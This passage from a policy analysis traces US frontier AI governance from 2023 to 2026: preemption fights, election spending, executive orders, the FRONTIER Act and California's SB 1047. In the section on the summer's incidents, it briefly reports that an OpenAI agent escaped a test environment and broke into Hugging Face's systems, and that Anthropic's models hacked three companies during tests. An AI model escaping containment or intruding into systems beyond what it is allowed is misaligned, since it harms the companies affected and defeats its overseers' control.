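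However, signing an online petition takes little effort, and a narrative in a survey is much weaker than a year of campaigning. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports an exit poll in which more than half of US voters said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. Politicians had clearly stopped hesitating. But a data center is a large building that uses local land and power, and a voter who opposes one may have no opinion about toxin tests. Leicht would expect AI to become salient through familiar grievances like this.

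### The Senate rejects a ban on state AI laws

Preemption is when federal law overrides state law. The fight over preempting state AI laws is a good test of this view because Trump, much of the industry and the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee all wanted preemption, and Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress.

The chair, Ted Cruz, suggested the idea at a hearing in May 2025. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Cruz it was hard to imagine complying with 50 different sets of rules. The first proposal would have banned states from regulating AI for ten years. Lawmakers then changed it so that states could get certain federal subsidies for broadband or AI infrastructure only if they refrained from regulating AI. Brown and O'Brien (2025), in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, report that most Republican governors signed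 a letter opposing it. Parents whose children had died after online harms also asked senators to remove it.

Cruz negotiated a five-year version with Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. It was meant to spare child protection laws and a Tennessee law against copying musicians' voices. Cruz said Trump had called the deal terrific. Blackburn then abandoned the deal and joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, in an amendment to strike the whole provision. The Senate passed the amendment 99 to 1 on July 1, with Cruz voting in favor.

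Senators were less united than the margin suggests. Cruz claimed that the compromise would have passed easily if Blackburn had stayed, and Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, who opposed the ban, said that only hours earlier it had looked as if it might survive. Once the deal collapsed, supporters had little reason to cast an unpopular vote for a measure that was going to fail. Still, the president and the industry lost, and party loyalty does not explain why. Republican governors were defending their own power to make laws, and Blackburn wanted to protect a law that mattered to Tennessee's musicians.

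Trump asked Congress in November to put preemption in the annual defense bill or pass it separately. On December 2, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said the defense bill was not the best place for it, as Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025) reports. Democrats and several Republican lawmakers and governors had opposed the plan.

### Trump tries without Congress

Nine days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14365. Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump’s national AI standard* (2026) explains that a president cannot preempt state law by order because only Congress has that power, so Trump directed federal agencies to use lawsuits, grants and their existing authority against the states. The table compares the deadlines in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) with later reports from the National Law Review and Broadband Breakfast's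 *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

| Step | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court | 30 days | Began work in January 2026 |
| Commerce Department list of "onerous" state laws | 90 days | Unfinished in late May |
| Notice making states on that list ineligible for some broadband money | 90 days | Depended on the list |
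| Federal Trade Commission statement on when its ban on deception overrides state AI laws | 90 days | Commissioners voted 2–0 on July 1 to seek comments on a draft |
| Federal Communications Commission proceeding on a national disclosure standard | 90 days after the list | Unfinished in late May |
| White House proposal for legislation | None | Four-page framework released on March 20 |

The task force soon had a case. On April 9, Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado over its AI Act, arguing among other things that the law would force it to change what its chatbot Grok said. The Justice Department joined the suit two weeks later, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026). The department argued that the act encouraged discrimination because it exempted the use of AI to increase diversity. The head of the department's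 Civil Rights Division described the suit as a stand against "woke DEI standards" in Fox News' *Trump DOJ jumps into Musk xAI court battle*. A dispute about how to test hiring software had become part of the national argument over diversity policy, much as Leicht's theory predicts.

On May 14, before any court had ruled, Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed a weaker replacement for the state's 2024 AI act. The new law relied on giving people notice, and the privacy group EPIC complained that it removed important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have hurried the change, but Colorado might have weakened the original act anyway, since Polis had signed it reluctantly and legislators had already delayed its start.

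In March, the White House and Republican leaders in Congress tried for the third time to preempt state AI laws, hoping to attach the measure to a package of children's online safety bills (PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption of State AI*). In June, a Republican and a Democrat in the House released a draft bill that would freeze for three years state laws on how companies build AI models. In return, large developers would have to publish safety frameworks and hire independent auditors (Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026).

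By the start of December 2026, Congress had passed none of these proposals, and Democrats had won control of both chambers starting in January. The Democrat behind a later bill, the FRONTIER Act, was rewriting it to override only state laws weaker than its own requirements. State resistance still crossed party lines. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), a Republican legislator from Utah objects to a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI", while the head of a technology trade group calls for one national standard.

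Over this period, Trump could cancel a federal rule in a day and make it riskier for states to keep their own laws, but he could not create a national standard. The fight was mostly about which level of government may regulate. The bipartisan draft of a frontier law relied for its content on safety frameworks, which technical specialists had devised. Parties and presidents may decide whether a frontier law exists and who enforces it, but technical staff still supply much of what it requires.

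### AI money in the 2026 elections

Two networks of super PACs spent heavily on opposite sides in the midterms. The figures below come mainly from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published shortly after the vote, and the donor details come from the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026).

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules in place of state laws | Stricter regulation |
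| Main donors | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman; investors including Marc Andreessen | Anthropic, its chief executive Dario Amodei, and donors who have not been named publicly |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |
| New York primary involving Alex Bores | $8 million against | $15 million in support |

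Anthropic gave at least $20 million to the Public First side. It stipulated that the money could not go toward elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

The win rates are weak evidence of influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. The Bores race is better evidence. Bores, a state legislator and the main author of New York's frontier law, lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Industry money may have contributed, and the defeat could deter other legislators. But Bores's supporters at Public First spent nearly twice as much as the opposing network.

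The victory also had a cost. After OpenAI employees objected strongly, Brockman dropped plans to give Leading the Future another $25 million.

The general election went worse for the industry. Leading the Future and a closely linked group put more than $4 million into the campaign of Darline Graham, a Republican senator who lost in strongly Republican South Carolina. In an exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Two candidates who had written major AI laws, one in Colorado and one in California, won House seats with Public First's help. These results do not prove that voters rejected AI money, because the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections and voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran, as The Straits Times' *US midterms* notes.

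Some winners also disappointed their backers. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida and came out in favor of state AI regulations.

Money can also go directly to a president's allies. Brockman gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC aligned with Trump, in the second half of 2025 (Singh, 2026, *Trump-aligned MAGA Inc. super PAC enters 2026 with $300 million stockpile*). Trump signed the order against state AI laws in the same period. But if Cruz's account of the Senate deal is right, Trump favored limits on state laws before that period, so the gift cannot explain why he first took that position.

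### Lobbying and the advantage of the status quo

Campaign spending is easier to count than lobbying. US companies must disclose what they pay lobbyists and which subjects the lobbyists discuss, but they do not have to divide the cost by subject. Hillier, in *Feeling the Elephant*, cites a late 2024 report of Microsoft paying one firm $60,000. The report lists AI alongside cloud computing, privacy, supply chains and government surveillance, without showing how much of the money went on AI. Any total for AI lobbying would either include a lot of unrelated work or leave out much that was relevant, so there is no reliable figure to compare with election spending.

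The best evidence on whether lobbying money works comes from subjects other than AI. For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues wanted to avoid studying only famous scandals and successful bills, so they sampled organizations from lobbying disclosures between 1999 and 2002 and asked a lobbyist at each one to name the last federal issue he or she had worked on. This gave them 98 issues, from trade with China to payments for social workers in nursing facilities. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials and followed each issue for about four years.

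On most issues, little changed. Defending existing policy was one of the best single predictors of a side's success, and a better one than how much money it had. About 40% of policy advocates worked in government, so advocacy was not just outsiders trying to influence neutral officials.

This helps explain both halves of the US record. The industry kept losing on preemption, where it was trying to change existing policy. Congress had passed no federal frontier rules, and the industry could defend that situation without winning many votes. A spokesman for Leading the Future made the same point after the election, noting that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Wealthy companies may therefore look powerful in Washington when they are mainly benefiting from how hard it is to pass any law.

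The study has two gaps that matter for AI. Baumgartner and colleagues did their fieldwork before the Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* decision opened the way to unlimited outside spending. They also acknowledge that they probably undercounted issues handled only by agencies, because the engineers and lawyers who work on regulations often do not register as lobbyists. If developers' technical staff shape rules by helping an agency choose a test, a study of this kind would largely miss their influence.

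### Losing quiet influence or winning in public

Companies usually prefer to settle rules quietly, so millions of dollars in election spending could mean that quiet methods had stopped working. It could also mean that companies can win in public as well, as German banks did over capital rules.

The advertisements fit neither reading very well. One described an Oregon Democrat as standing up to drug companies. Another, for a Texas Republican, discussed technology investment and competition with China without mentioning AI directly, according to Gold (2025), in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*. The donors spent openly but did not ask voters to support their position on AI. They may have been seeking goodwill from future legislators to use later in private.

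As public hostility grew, the networks also moved away from close contests. Sledge calculated that only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general election races. The industry may have concluded that its support would hurt a candidate. But Public First also moved away from these races, even though its cause was popular, so another reason may be that outside money has more effect in primaries, where fewer people vote.

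A future federal bill could help distinguish these explanations. Suppose it requires independent audits of frontier models, and the companies want two changes. One would remove the audits, which newspapers would report. The other would narrow the definition of a "new model" so that most updates would not need an audit, which few voters would notice.

If companies lose the vote on removing audits but legislators of both parties accept the narrower definition, the companies have kept their quiet influence. If they win both after campaigning openly against audits, they can also win in public. If they lose both, they have lost both kinds of influence. If support for the definition comes mainly from legislators whose campaigns the companies funded, and similar legislators who received nothing vote differently, money is a likelier explanation than expertise. The bill's failure would be much weaker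 evidence, since most proposals fail regardless of who opposes them.

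## Does a crisis move power to legislators? The United States government, 2023 to 2026

Frontier AI has alarmed US policymakers three times: after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, after Anthropic announced its Mythos Preview model in April 2026, and in the summer of 2026, when AI models broke into real companies' systems during tests. President Biden responded to ChatGPT with an executive order, and President Trump responded to Mythos with another. Members of Congress held hearings and wrote bills throughout, but by early December 2026 they had not passed a law on frontier models.

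### Public attention from 2022 to 2026

Since before ChatGPT's release, the Pew Research Center has asked Americans how they feel about the growing use of AI in daily life. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, and was still 50% in 2025. Over the same period, the share who had heard a lot about AI rose from 26% to 47%. Concern about AI therefore jumped within months of ChatGPT's release and stayed high after the first headlines faded.

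Far fewer people put AI ahead of other problems. When Gallup asked people to name the nation's most important problem, the category closest to AI was the advancement of computers and technology, and about 1% or fewer named it through 2025. Even that small a share could matter if it lasted, because it would put AI among the issues Lavertu classes as higher-attention, alongside the environment. But Congress still delegated heavily in its environmental laws, so more attention to AI would not guarantee that Congress wrote the details of AI rules itself.

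By 2026, 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI, according to an Annenberg survey cited in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026). The November election offers better evidence of salience, because people can hold that opinion without voting on it. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers.

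The 56% is not comparable with Gallup's figures, which count only top concerns. 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* puts AI outside the top three issues and perhaps fourth or fifth among the reasons voters turned against the governing party. 80,000 Hours wants strong AI laws, so it has no obvious motive to play the issue down. Attention to AI had probably risen well above its 2022 level by the election, but it was too early to know whether the increase would last.

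### ChatGPT and Biden's executive order

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a Senate subcommittee one of the first detailed plans senators had received for regulating frontier AI. He called for independent audits, safety standards based on tests for dangerous capabilities, and a new agency to license the most capable models. The senators who led the hearing, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, proposed their own licensing system that September.

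Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine closed forums with executives, researchers and advocates. The roadmap that followed in May 2024 left committees to draft the bills. Later in the same Congress, a bipartisan group of senators introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act*. The bill, which did not become law, would have created an AI safety review office in the Commerce Department.

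The White House moved faster by negotiating with the companies. In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to test their models before release, with outside experts doing some of the testing. They also promised to share information about risks and protect their models from theft. The government could not force them to keep these promises.

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 three months later. It made part of the arrangement a legal duty under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president demand information from industry.

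| Decision | Who took it under the order | Where the content came from |
|---|---|---|
| Headline duty: report training plans and safety tests to the government | The president | Companies had already promised to test models and share information |
| Who is covered: models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The president | Researchers and developers' employees had proposed using computation; the order gave no reason for the figure |
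| How to measure risk | Companies at first, then NIST through guidelines | The companies' own adversarial tests |
| Who judges compliance | The government could check that companies reported, but no model had to pass | The companies had offered outside testing, not government approval |
| Who may revise the rule | The commerce secretary could change the threshold; a later president could cancel the order | Existing presidential powers |

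Outside researchers estimated that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, had taken about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. The threshold was five times higher, so the order would mainly affect future models. Until NIST finished its guidelines, developers had to report the results of any relevant tests they had run. Congress's only contribution was the law the order relied on, which it had passed during the Korean War. The president therefore gained most of the formal power, while the companies' technical staff kept most of the control over measurement.

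In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have required quarterly reports, but it never took effect. The Republican platform had promised to repeal Biden's order, and Trump revoked it on his first day in office. Public concern about AI had barely changed in the meantime. If Congress had put the reporting duty in a statute, Trump would have needed its votes to repeal it.

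The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the leading federal bill, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations", the same number and wording as in Biden's order, which is no longer in force.

### Mythos and Trump's executive order

Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit security flaws in software. According to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, the announcement alarmed officials in an administration that had tried to minimize AI regulation. Gold, in *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models*, describes similar alarm on Wall Street. Both accounts describe attention among officials and executives, which Lavertu warns can be high even when public attention is low.

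Government agencies then competed for control. In May, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* that the Commerce Department was deciding who could use Mythos while fighting the intelligence agencies over who should be in charge. Commerce's testing center was poorly placed to compete. The Associated Press reports that the center hired a director in April and dismissed him within days.

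Trump planned to sign an order on May 20, and some of the executives invited to the ceremony were already on their way when the White House postponed it. He told reporters that parts of the order could have been "a blocker" to AI development. A draft from that month gave the government up to 90 days to review a new model before release. Gold's industry sources said many companies wanted a shorter period because models were improving quickly. On June 1, a meeting of Trump's advisers and cabinet officials helped get a new version approved. Trump signed it the next day as Executive Order 14409, which gave the government up to 30 days for the review.

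The major developers had dealt directly with the White House on the order, according to Gold. They included Anthropic, although the Pentagon had blacklisted it after a dispute over safeguards on its models in classified military systems. The companies got the shorter review they wanted, but that does not prove they caused the change, because Trump himself worried about slowing American companies in their competition with China.

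Only the government has binding duties under the order. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) describes compulsory directives to improve the security of federal computer systems, and a software-flaw clearinghouse that companies can choose to join. Developers may decline to submit their models for review, and the order bars using the review to create a licensing system.

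The order gives security agencies more say than Biden's order did over two of the five decisions in a rule: who is covered and how to measure risk. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that the Treasury, the National Security Agency and CISA (the federal cybersecurity agency) were to develop a classified process for testing models' abilities. Mondaq's *AI* (2026) explains that the classified benchmarks determine which models the review covers. Secrecy may stop a developer from training a model to score just below the cut-off, but it also prevents legislators and voters from seeing whether the cut-off is sensible. The order does not let the agencies block a release, whatever they find.

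Companies also keep some influence over the next step, because they are to help the administration choose the "trusted partners" that get early access to new models (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*).

### What the White House could do without Congress

The administration soon showed that it did not need voluntary cooperation. In June, it imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models from public access. It also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 models to approved partners. Members of Congress from both parties demanded to know the legal basis for the controls, and the legal technology company Legion LegalTech sued. The Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of the month but reserved the right to reconsider.

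This is strong evidence against the idea that developers always control the outcome because they know more. The administration blocked a product worth a great deal of money to one of the best-informed companies in the industry. However, it used a temporary ban, which did not require it to decide what a safe release would look like. Writing a lasting standard would require that decision and the knowledge to make it.

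When officials turned to standards, they again consulted the developers. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) summarizes press reports of advanced talks between the White House and frontier companies about voluntary standards for releasing models. By July 27, the White House had given the companies its draft and was collecting their comments. No version was public at the end of the month. The administration was also considering an independent regulator with industry input, modeled on the body that oversees US stockbrokers.

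Culpepper's account of quiet politics describes this part of the episode well, even though AI was constantly in the news. The public could read about the dangers of new models but not about the proposed tests. Not all the companies wanted weak rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded to the June order by calling for mandatory third-party testing.

### The House draft and the summer's incidents

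Two days after Trump signed the order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Obernolte is a computer engineer with a graduate degree in AI, so he needed less help than most members to understand the subject.

Most of the safety rules came from existing state laws. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) describes the draft as raising leading state laws on transparency, audits and whistleblowers to national standards. In exchange, the draft included the three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) lists the laws the freeze would have affected, including California's requirement that developers publish summaries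 of their training data.

Opposition came quickly, much of it from Trahan's own side. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reports that a coalition of Massachusetts groups asked Trahan to reconsider the limits on state laws. Democrats who led a separate House commission on AI said the draft could not be the basis for productive talks, according to Hendrix. Two technology trade groups supported the draft.

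The sponsors spent seven weeks revising the safety provisions and introduced them on July 23 as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act.

| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| State laws it would displace | Laws specifically regulating the development of AI models, for three years | New duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting |
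| Who has to publish a safety framework | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue | Frontier developers that took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years |
| Outside checks | Licensed auditors every six months | A yearly audit, plus continuing assessment of the very largest developers |
| Federal overseer | Commerce's testing center, with $100 million a year | A new under secretary of commerce |
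| Whistleblowers | Protected from retaliation | No protection |

A company with $60 million in revenue and $2 billion in spending would have avoided the June draft's main duties but not the July bill's. The bill's narrower limits on state laws also won over some critics. The advocacy group Public Knowledge had opposed the draft but endorsed the bill, according to a press release archived by Capitol Releases.

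The incidents that dominated the summer's news came late in this process. On July 16, the AI software platform Hugging Face disclosed that an intruder had entered its systems. Five days later, OpenAI admitted that the intruder was its AI agent, which had escaped from a test environment. The printed text of the FRONTIER Act is dated the next day, July 22. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during tests that it had mistakenly left connected to the internet.

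Supporters used the news to argue for the bill. In *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, calls the OpenAI escape the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". The incident gave supporters a better argument, but little of the bill's text came from it, because the June draft already required developers to report critical incidents and to manage the risk of models evading oversight.

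The bill would not necessarily have made such an incident public, either. Developers would have 72 hours to report it to the under secretary through a confidential channel. State attorneys general could ask to see the reports, but Congress and the president would get only a yearly summary without company names.

Other members responded with bills. Senator Mark Warner proposed testing before deployment, and Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed a way to shut down the most powerful systems. In September, 107 House Democrats asked the speaker to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that by then eleven bills containing most of the June package had cleared the House Science Committee, but none had reached the House floor. The sponsors had split up their draft because a single bill might have had to pass through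 eight committees.

### The five decisions in the July bill

The FRONTIER Act would write more of the rules for frontier AI into federal law than either president's order did, but Congress would still leave much of their content to others.

| Decision | Who would take it |
|---|---|
| Headline duty | Congress: large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Who is covered | Congress sets the thresholds; the under secretary may raise them |
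| How to measure risk | Developers choose their tests and danger levels, subject to federal minimum requirements; evaluators propose their own methods |
| Who judges compliance | Auditors and licensed evaluators that the developers hire |
| Who may revise the rule | Developers revise their frameworks; the under secretary revises the minimum requirements |

The under secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If more efficient training let dangerous models fall below a threshold, as in the Safety Plan Act example, the under secretary would have to ask Congress to lower it. The bill does count computation used to modify a model after its original training, which would keep some models above the threshold.

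Evaluators of the largest developers would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $5 billion in benefits but might contribute to an attack that causes $100 billion in damage. The model would pass if the chance of the attack were 1%, making the expected damage $1 billion, but fail if the chance were 10%, making it $10 billion. No existing test can reliably distinguish a 1% chance from a 10% chance, so the result would depend on who makes the estimate and how.

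Each of these developers would choose and hire its own evaluator from those the government had licensed. An evaluator that wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. To counter this, evaluators would have to show that they were independent of the industry to get a license, and they could lose it if models they had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. No developer covered by the yearly audit, whatever its size, could make an auditor's payment depend on the result.

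Evaluators could recommend corrections, but only the commerce secretary could suspend a model, and only if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and renewal would require a new finding (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on those grounds. Congress would thus limit the kind of improvised action the administration took in June, although the president would still choose the commerce secretary.

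Fathom, a nonprofit that takes no money from frontier companies, says it developed and promoted the idea of licensed evaluators. Specialists outside the government still supplied the content, but they did not work for the developers. McCarty's model leaves out this possibility because it assumes that only the regulated firm has useful knowledge.

The new regulator might struggle to use its powers. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that a single line in the definitions creates the under secretary, who must write rules on safety frameworks, evaluators' licenses and changes to models. The bill allows 180 days for each. An office without experienced staff would probably borrow from existing company practice, which the bill already directs developers to incorporate in their frameworks.

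### The midterms and Trahan's November version

Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act. The July bill would have stopped states from adding new duties in the areas it covered. The revised version would instead set a federal minimum and let states keep stricter laws.

Suppose the federal law requires a report within 72 hours and a state law requires one within 24. The July bill would block the state's deadline, but the November version would allow it. It is harder to say whether a state law is more protective if it has a 24-hour deadline but covers fewer kinds of incident. Broadband Breakfast asks who would decide. Judges probably would, unless Congress gives that job to an agency.

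The revised version would also expand incident reporting, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues. Developers would face new disclosure and audit rules when they use AI to create its own successors with little human involvement, known as recursive self-improvement. Voters who were angry about data centers had not asked for that provision, which addresses a risk that worries specialists. This suggests that public attention strengthened the people pushing for a law but did not determine what they put in it.

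Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him. Industry groups would also lose what they wanted most from a federal law, a single national standard. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes a series of defeats for companies seeking that standard and raises the question of whether a federal minimum would leave them with the same patchwork of state laws.

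Other legislators were preparing alternatives to Trahan's bill. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November. A bipartisan House caucus formed to help write AI bills and investigate incidents, partly by drawing on members' contacts in the industry. These contacts could inform legislators quickly, but they would also bring back the dependence on the industry that a well-staffed committee might reduce.

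Congress had not decided whether to create such a committee. Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming House speaker, had declined in October to rule out a special panel on AI, but some future committee leaders lobbied against one to protect their own authority. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee with the House, but on December 1 he lost the contest for Democratic leader to Schumer, who had not taken a position. A permanent committee would make it easier for legislators to learn about AI, which makes detailed legislation more likely in the extended delegation model. The model omits the loss to members who would have to give up control of the subject.

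At the start of December, Trahan was still rewriting the FRONTIER Act. Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January will expire, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### Attention or party control?

The two executive orders support the view that a sudden crisis helps presidents more than legislators. A president can act within weeks, while a bill has to get through committees, two chambers and perhaps a filibuster. AI developers gained influence too, because both presidents wanted their quick cooperation and needed their information. But the June export controls show that a crisis can also give a president power over developers.

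It is harder to show that lasting attention has strengthened Congress. Members wrote more detailed bills in 2026 than in 2023, but by then they also had state laws to copy and three more years of experience with the technology. None of the bills had become law. Voters did get binding limits on data centers, but through ballot measures rather than Congress.

A change of party control explains some events, including the end of Biden's order, better than attention does. Trahan turned the limit on state laws into a minimum standard 16 days after Democrats won the House. Many Democrats had wanted that change since June, and Trahan would soon depend less on Republican votes.

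Party control cannot explain every change, because Republicans held the White House and both chambers of Congress when Trump moved from opposing oversight to reviewing new models. The discovery of what Mythos could do better explains that change. Republicans also held the House when Obernolte and Trahan narrowed their limits on state laws, probably in response to criticism from advocacy groups.

Democrats in the new Congress will also have too few votes to overcome a filibuster or a veto on their own. Even if every Democrat supports a bill, it will need four Senate Republicans to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republicans in the Senate and, in addition to the 259 House Democrats, 31 Republicans in the House. 80,000 Hours thinks an AI bill could probably get 60 Senate votes but that a veto would be much harder to overcome.

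### What a 2027 law would have to contain

A federal law passed in 2027 could show whether legislators had gained control, but only if its details differ from those of earlier state laws and company practices.

| Decision | Legislators would have taken control if the law... | Others would have kept control if the law... |
|---|---|---|
| Headline duty | Sets a level of risk that developers may not exceed | Tells developers to follow plans they write themselves |
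| Who is covered | Sets clear criteria and requires an agency to keep them up to date in both directions | Relies on a secret benchmark, or on a threshold that can only rise |
| How to measure risk | Names the risks and requires tests that a public body has approved | Lets each developer choose its tests |
| Who judges compliance | Has a public body assign evaluators | Lets developers choose their evaluators |
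| Who may revise the rule | Requires Congress to review major changes | Lets an agency or the developers make them alone |

A law could combine the two columns. For example, if Congress required a public body to approve the tests, legislators would decide who controls measurement, and the regulator would decide what the tests measure and how. If that body then approved the companies' existing tests without serious study, the developers' technical staff would still have made those measurement choices.

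The votes would help distinguish the effect of public attention from that of party control. If Trump signs a strict law, or enough Republicans vote to override a veto, the Democratic victory cannot fully explain it. Attention would be a likelier cause if the Republicans who supported the law came mainly from places where voters cared most about AI. If House Democrats pass a strict bill over nearly unanimous Republican opposition, party control would be the better explanation.

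Another incident could make the evidence harder to interpret. If Congress passed a law a month after an AI disaster, people would credit the disaster. The best check would be to compare the law with Trahan's November 2026 version. If the two were nearly identical, the disaster would explain why the law passed, but not who wrote it.

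## Who supplied the technical content of state frontier laws? California, New York and Illinois

The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act took most of its safety rules from laws that California, New York and Illinois had already passed. Those laws draw heavily on SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. California's committee reports and several of the lobbying letters are public, so many provisions can be traced to the people who proposed them.

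### SB 1047 and its sponsors

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. He said the bill drew heavily on President Biden's executive order, according to the page *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki. The bill used the order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

SB 1047 had three sponsors, as Californians call outside groups that propose or promote a bill. None was an AI developer: they were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of a research nonprofit; Encode Justice, a youth group; and Economic Security California Action, a progressive nonprofit. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, which relies on anonymous supporters of the bill, credits Economic Security with the idea of a public computing cluster and assumes that the Center for AI Safety supplied technical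 expertise. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, also advised Elon Musk's company xAI on safety, so these outside specialists had some connection to the industry.

The June 2024 version of the bill would have created a strong regulator (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2024). It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. Before training one, a developer would have to write a safety protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" against an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as a weapon that kills many people or a cyberattack that does $500 million in damage. The developer could not release a model that posed such a risk. A new Frontier Model Division would accredit auditors and, from 2027, update the computing threshold every year. From 2028, developers would need these auditors' approval.

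Even this version left most of the measurement to developers. Each protocol had to name tests that would give reasonable assurance, but the developer would choose them. The state could object that the tests were not good enough.

Senator Scott Wiener's office said the bill "codifies commitments that the largest AI companies have already voluntarily made", but Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it. Companies that had promised to test their models did not necessarily want a state attorney general to enforce that promise. The bill's duties also went beyond testing; for example, it banned the release of dangerous models.

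### The amendments Anthropic asked for

In July 2024, Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators amended it (Anthropic, 2024). Its letter clearly expresses the view that complexity should leave technical staff in charge. The company argued that safety practices were still a subject of original research and that state agencies might "simply be wrong" about which ones worked. It added that the proposed division would have no firsthand experience of building frontier models. Anthropic's leaders had spent months drafting the company's framework and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product.

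Anthropic therefore wanted each company to write its own protocol. Unless a catastrophe was imminent or had happened, the state would punish a company only for failing to publish or follow its protocol, or for lying about it. After a catastrophe, a poor protocol would count against the company in court.

Legislators adopted many of these ideas in August, and Wiener said the changes took Anthropic's concerns into account (Los Angeles Times, 2024). *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which Calvin wrote on behalf of one of the sponsors, lists the changes. The amendments removed the Frontier Model Division and gave its main powers to an existing state agency. They limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. They also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the usual negligence standard, which requires a company to act as a sensible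 company would in its position. A court could consider the quality of a developer's protocol when deciding whether the developer had met this standard.

Some changes made the bill stricter. Developers would have to publish redacted versions of their protocols and audit reports, and the state could write binding rules for auditors. Anthropic also did not get several changes it wanted, including a longer deadline for reporting incidents and the removal of a duty on cloud companies to identify certain customers. In a second letter, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill was about halfway between the original and its own proposal, and that the benefits "likely outweigh its costs".

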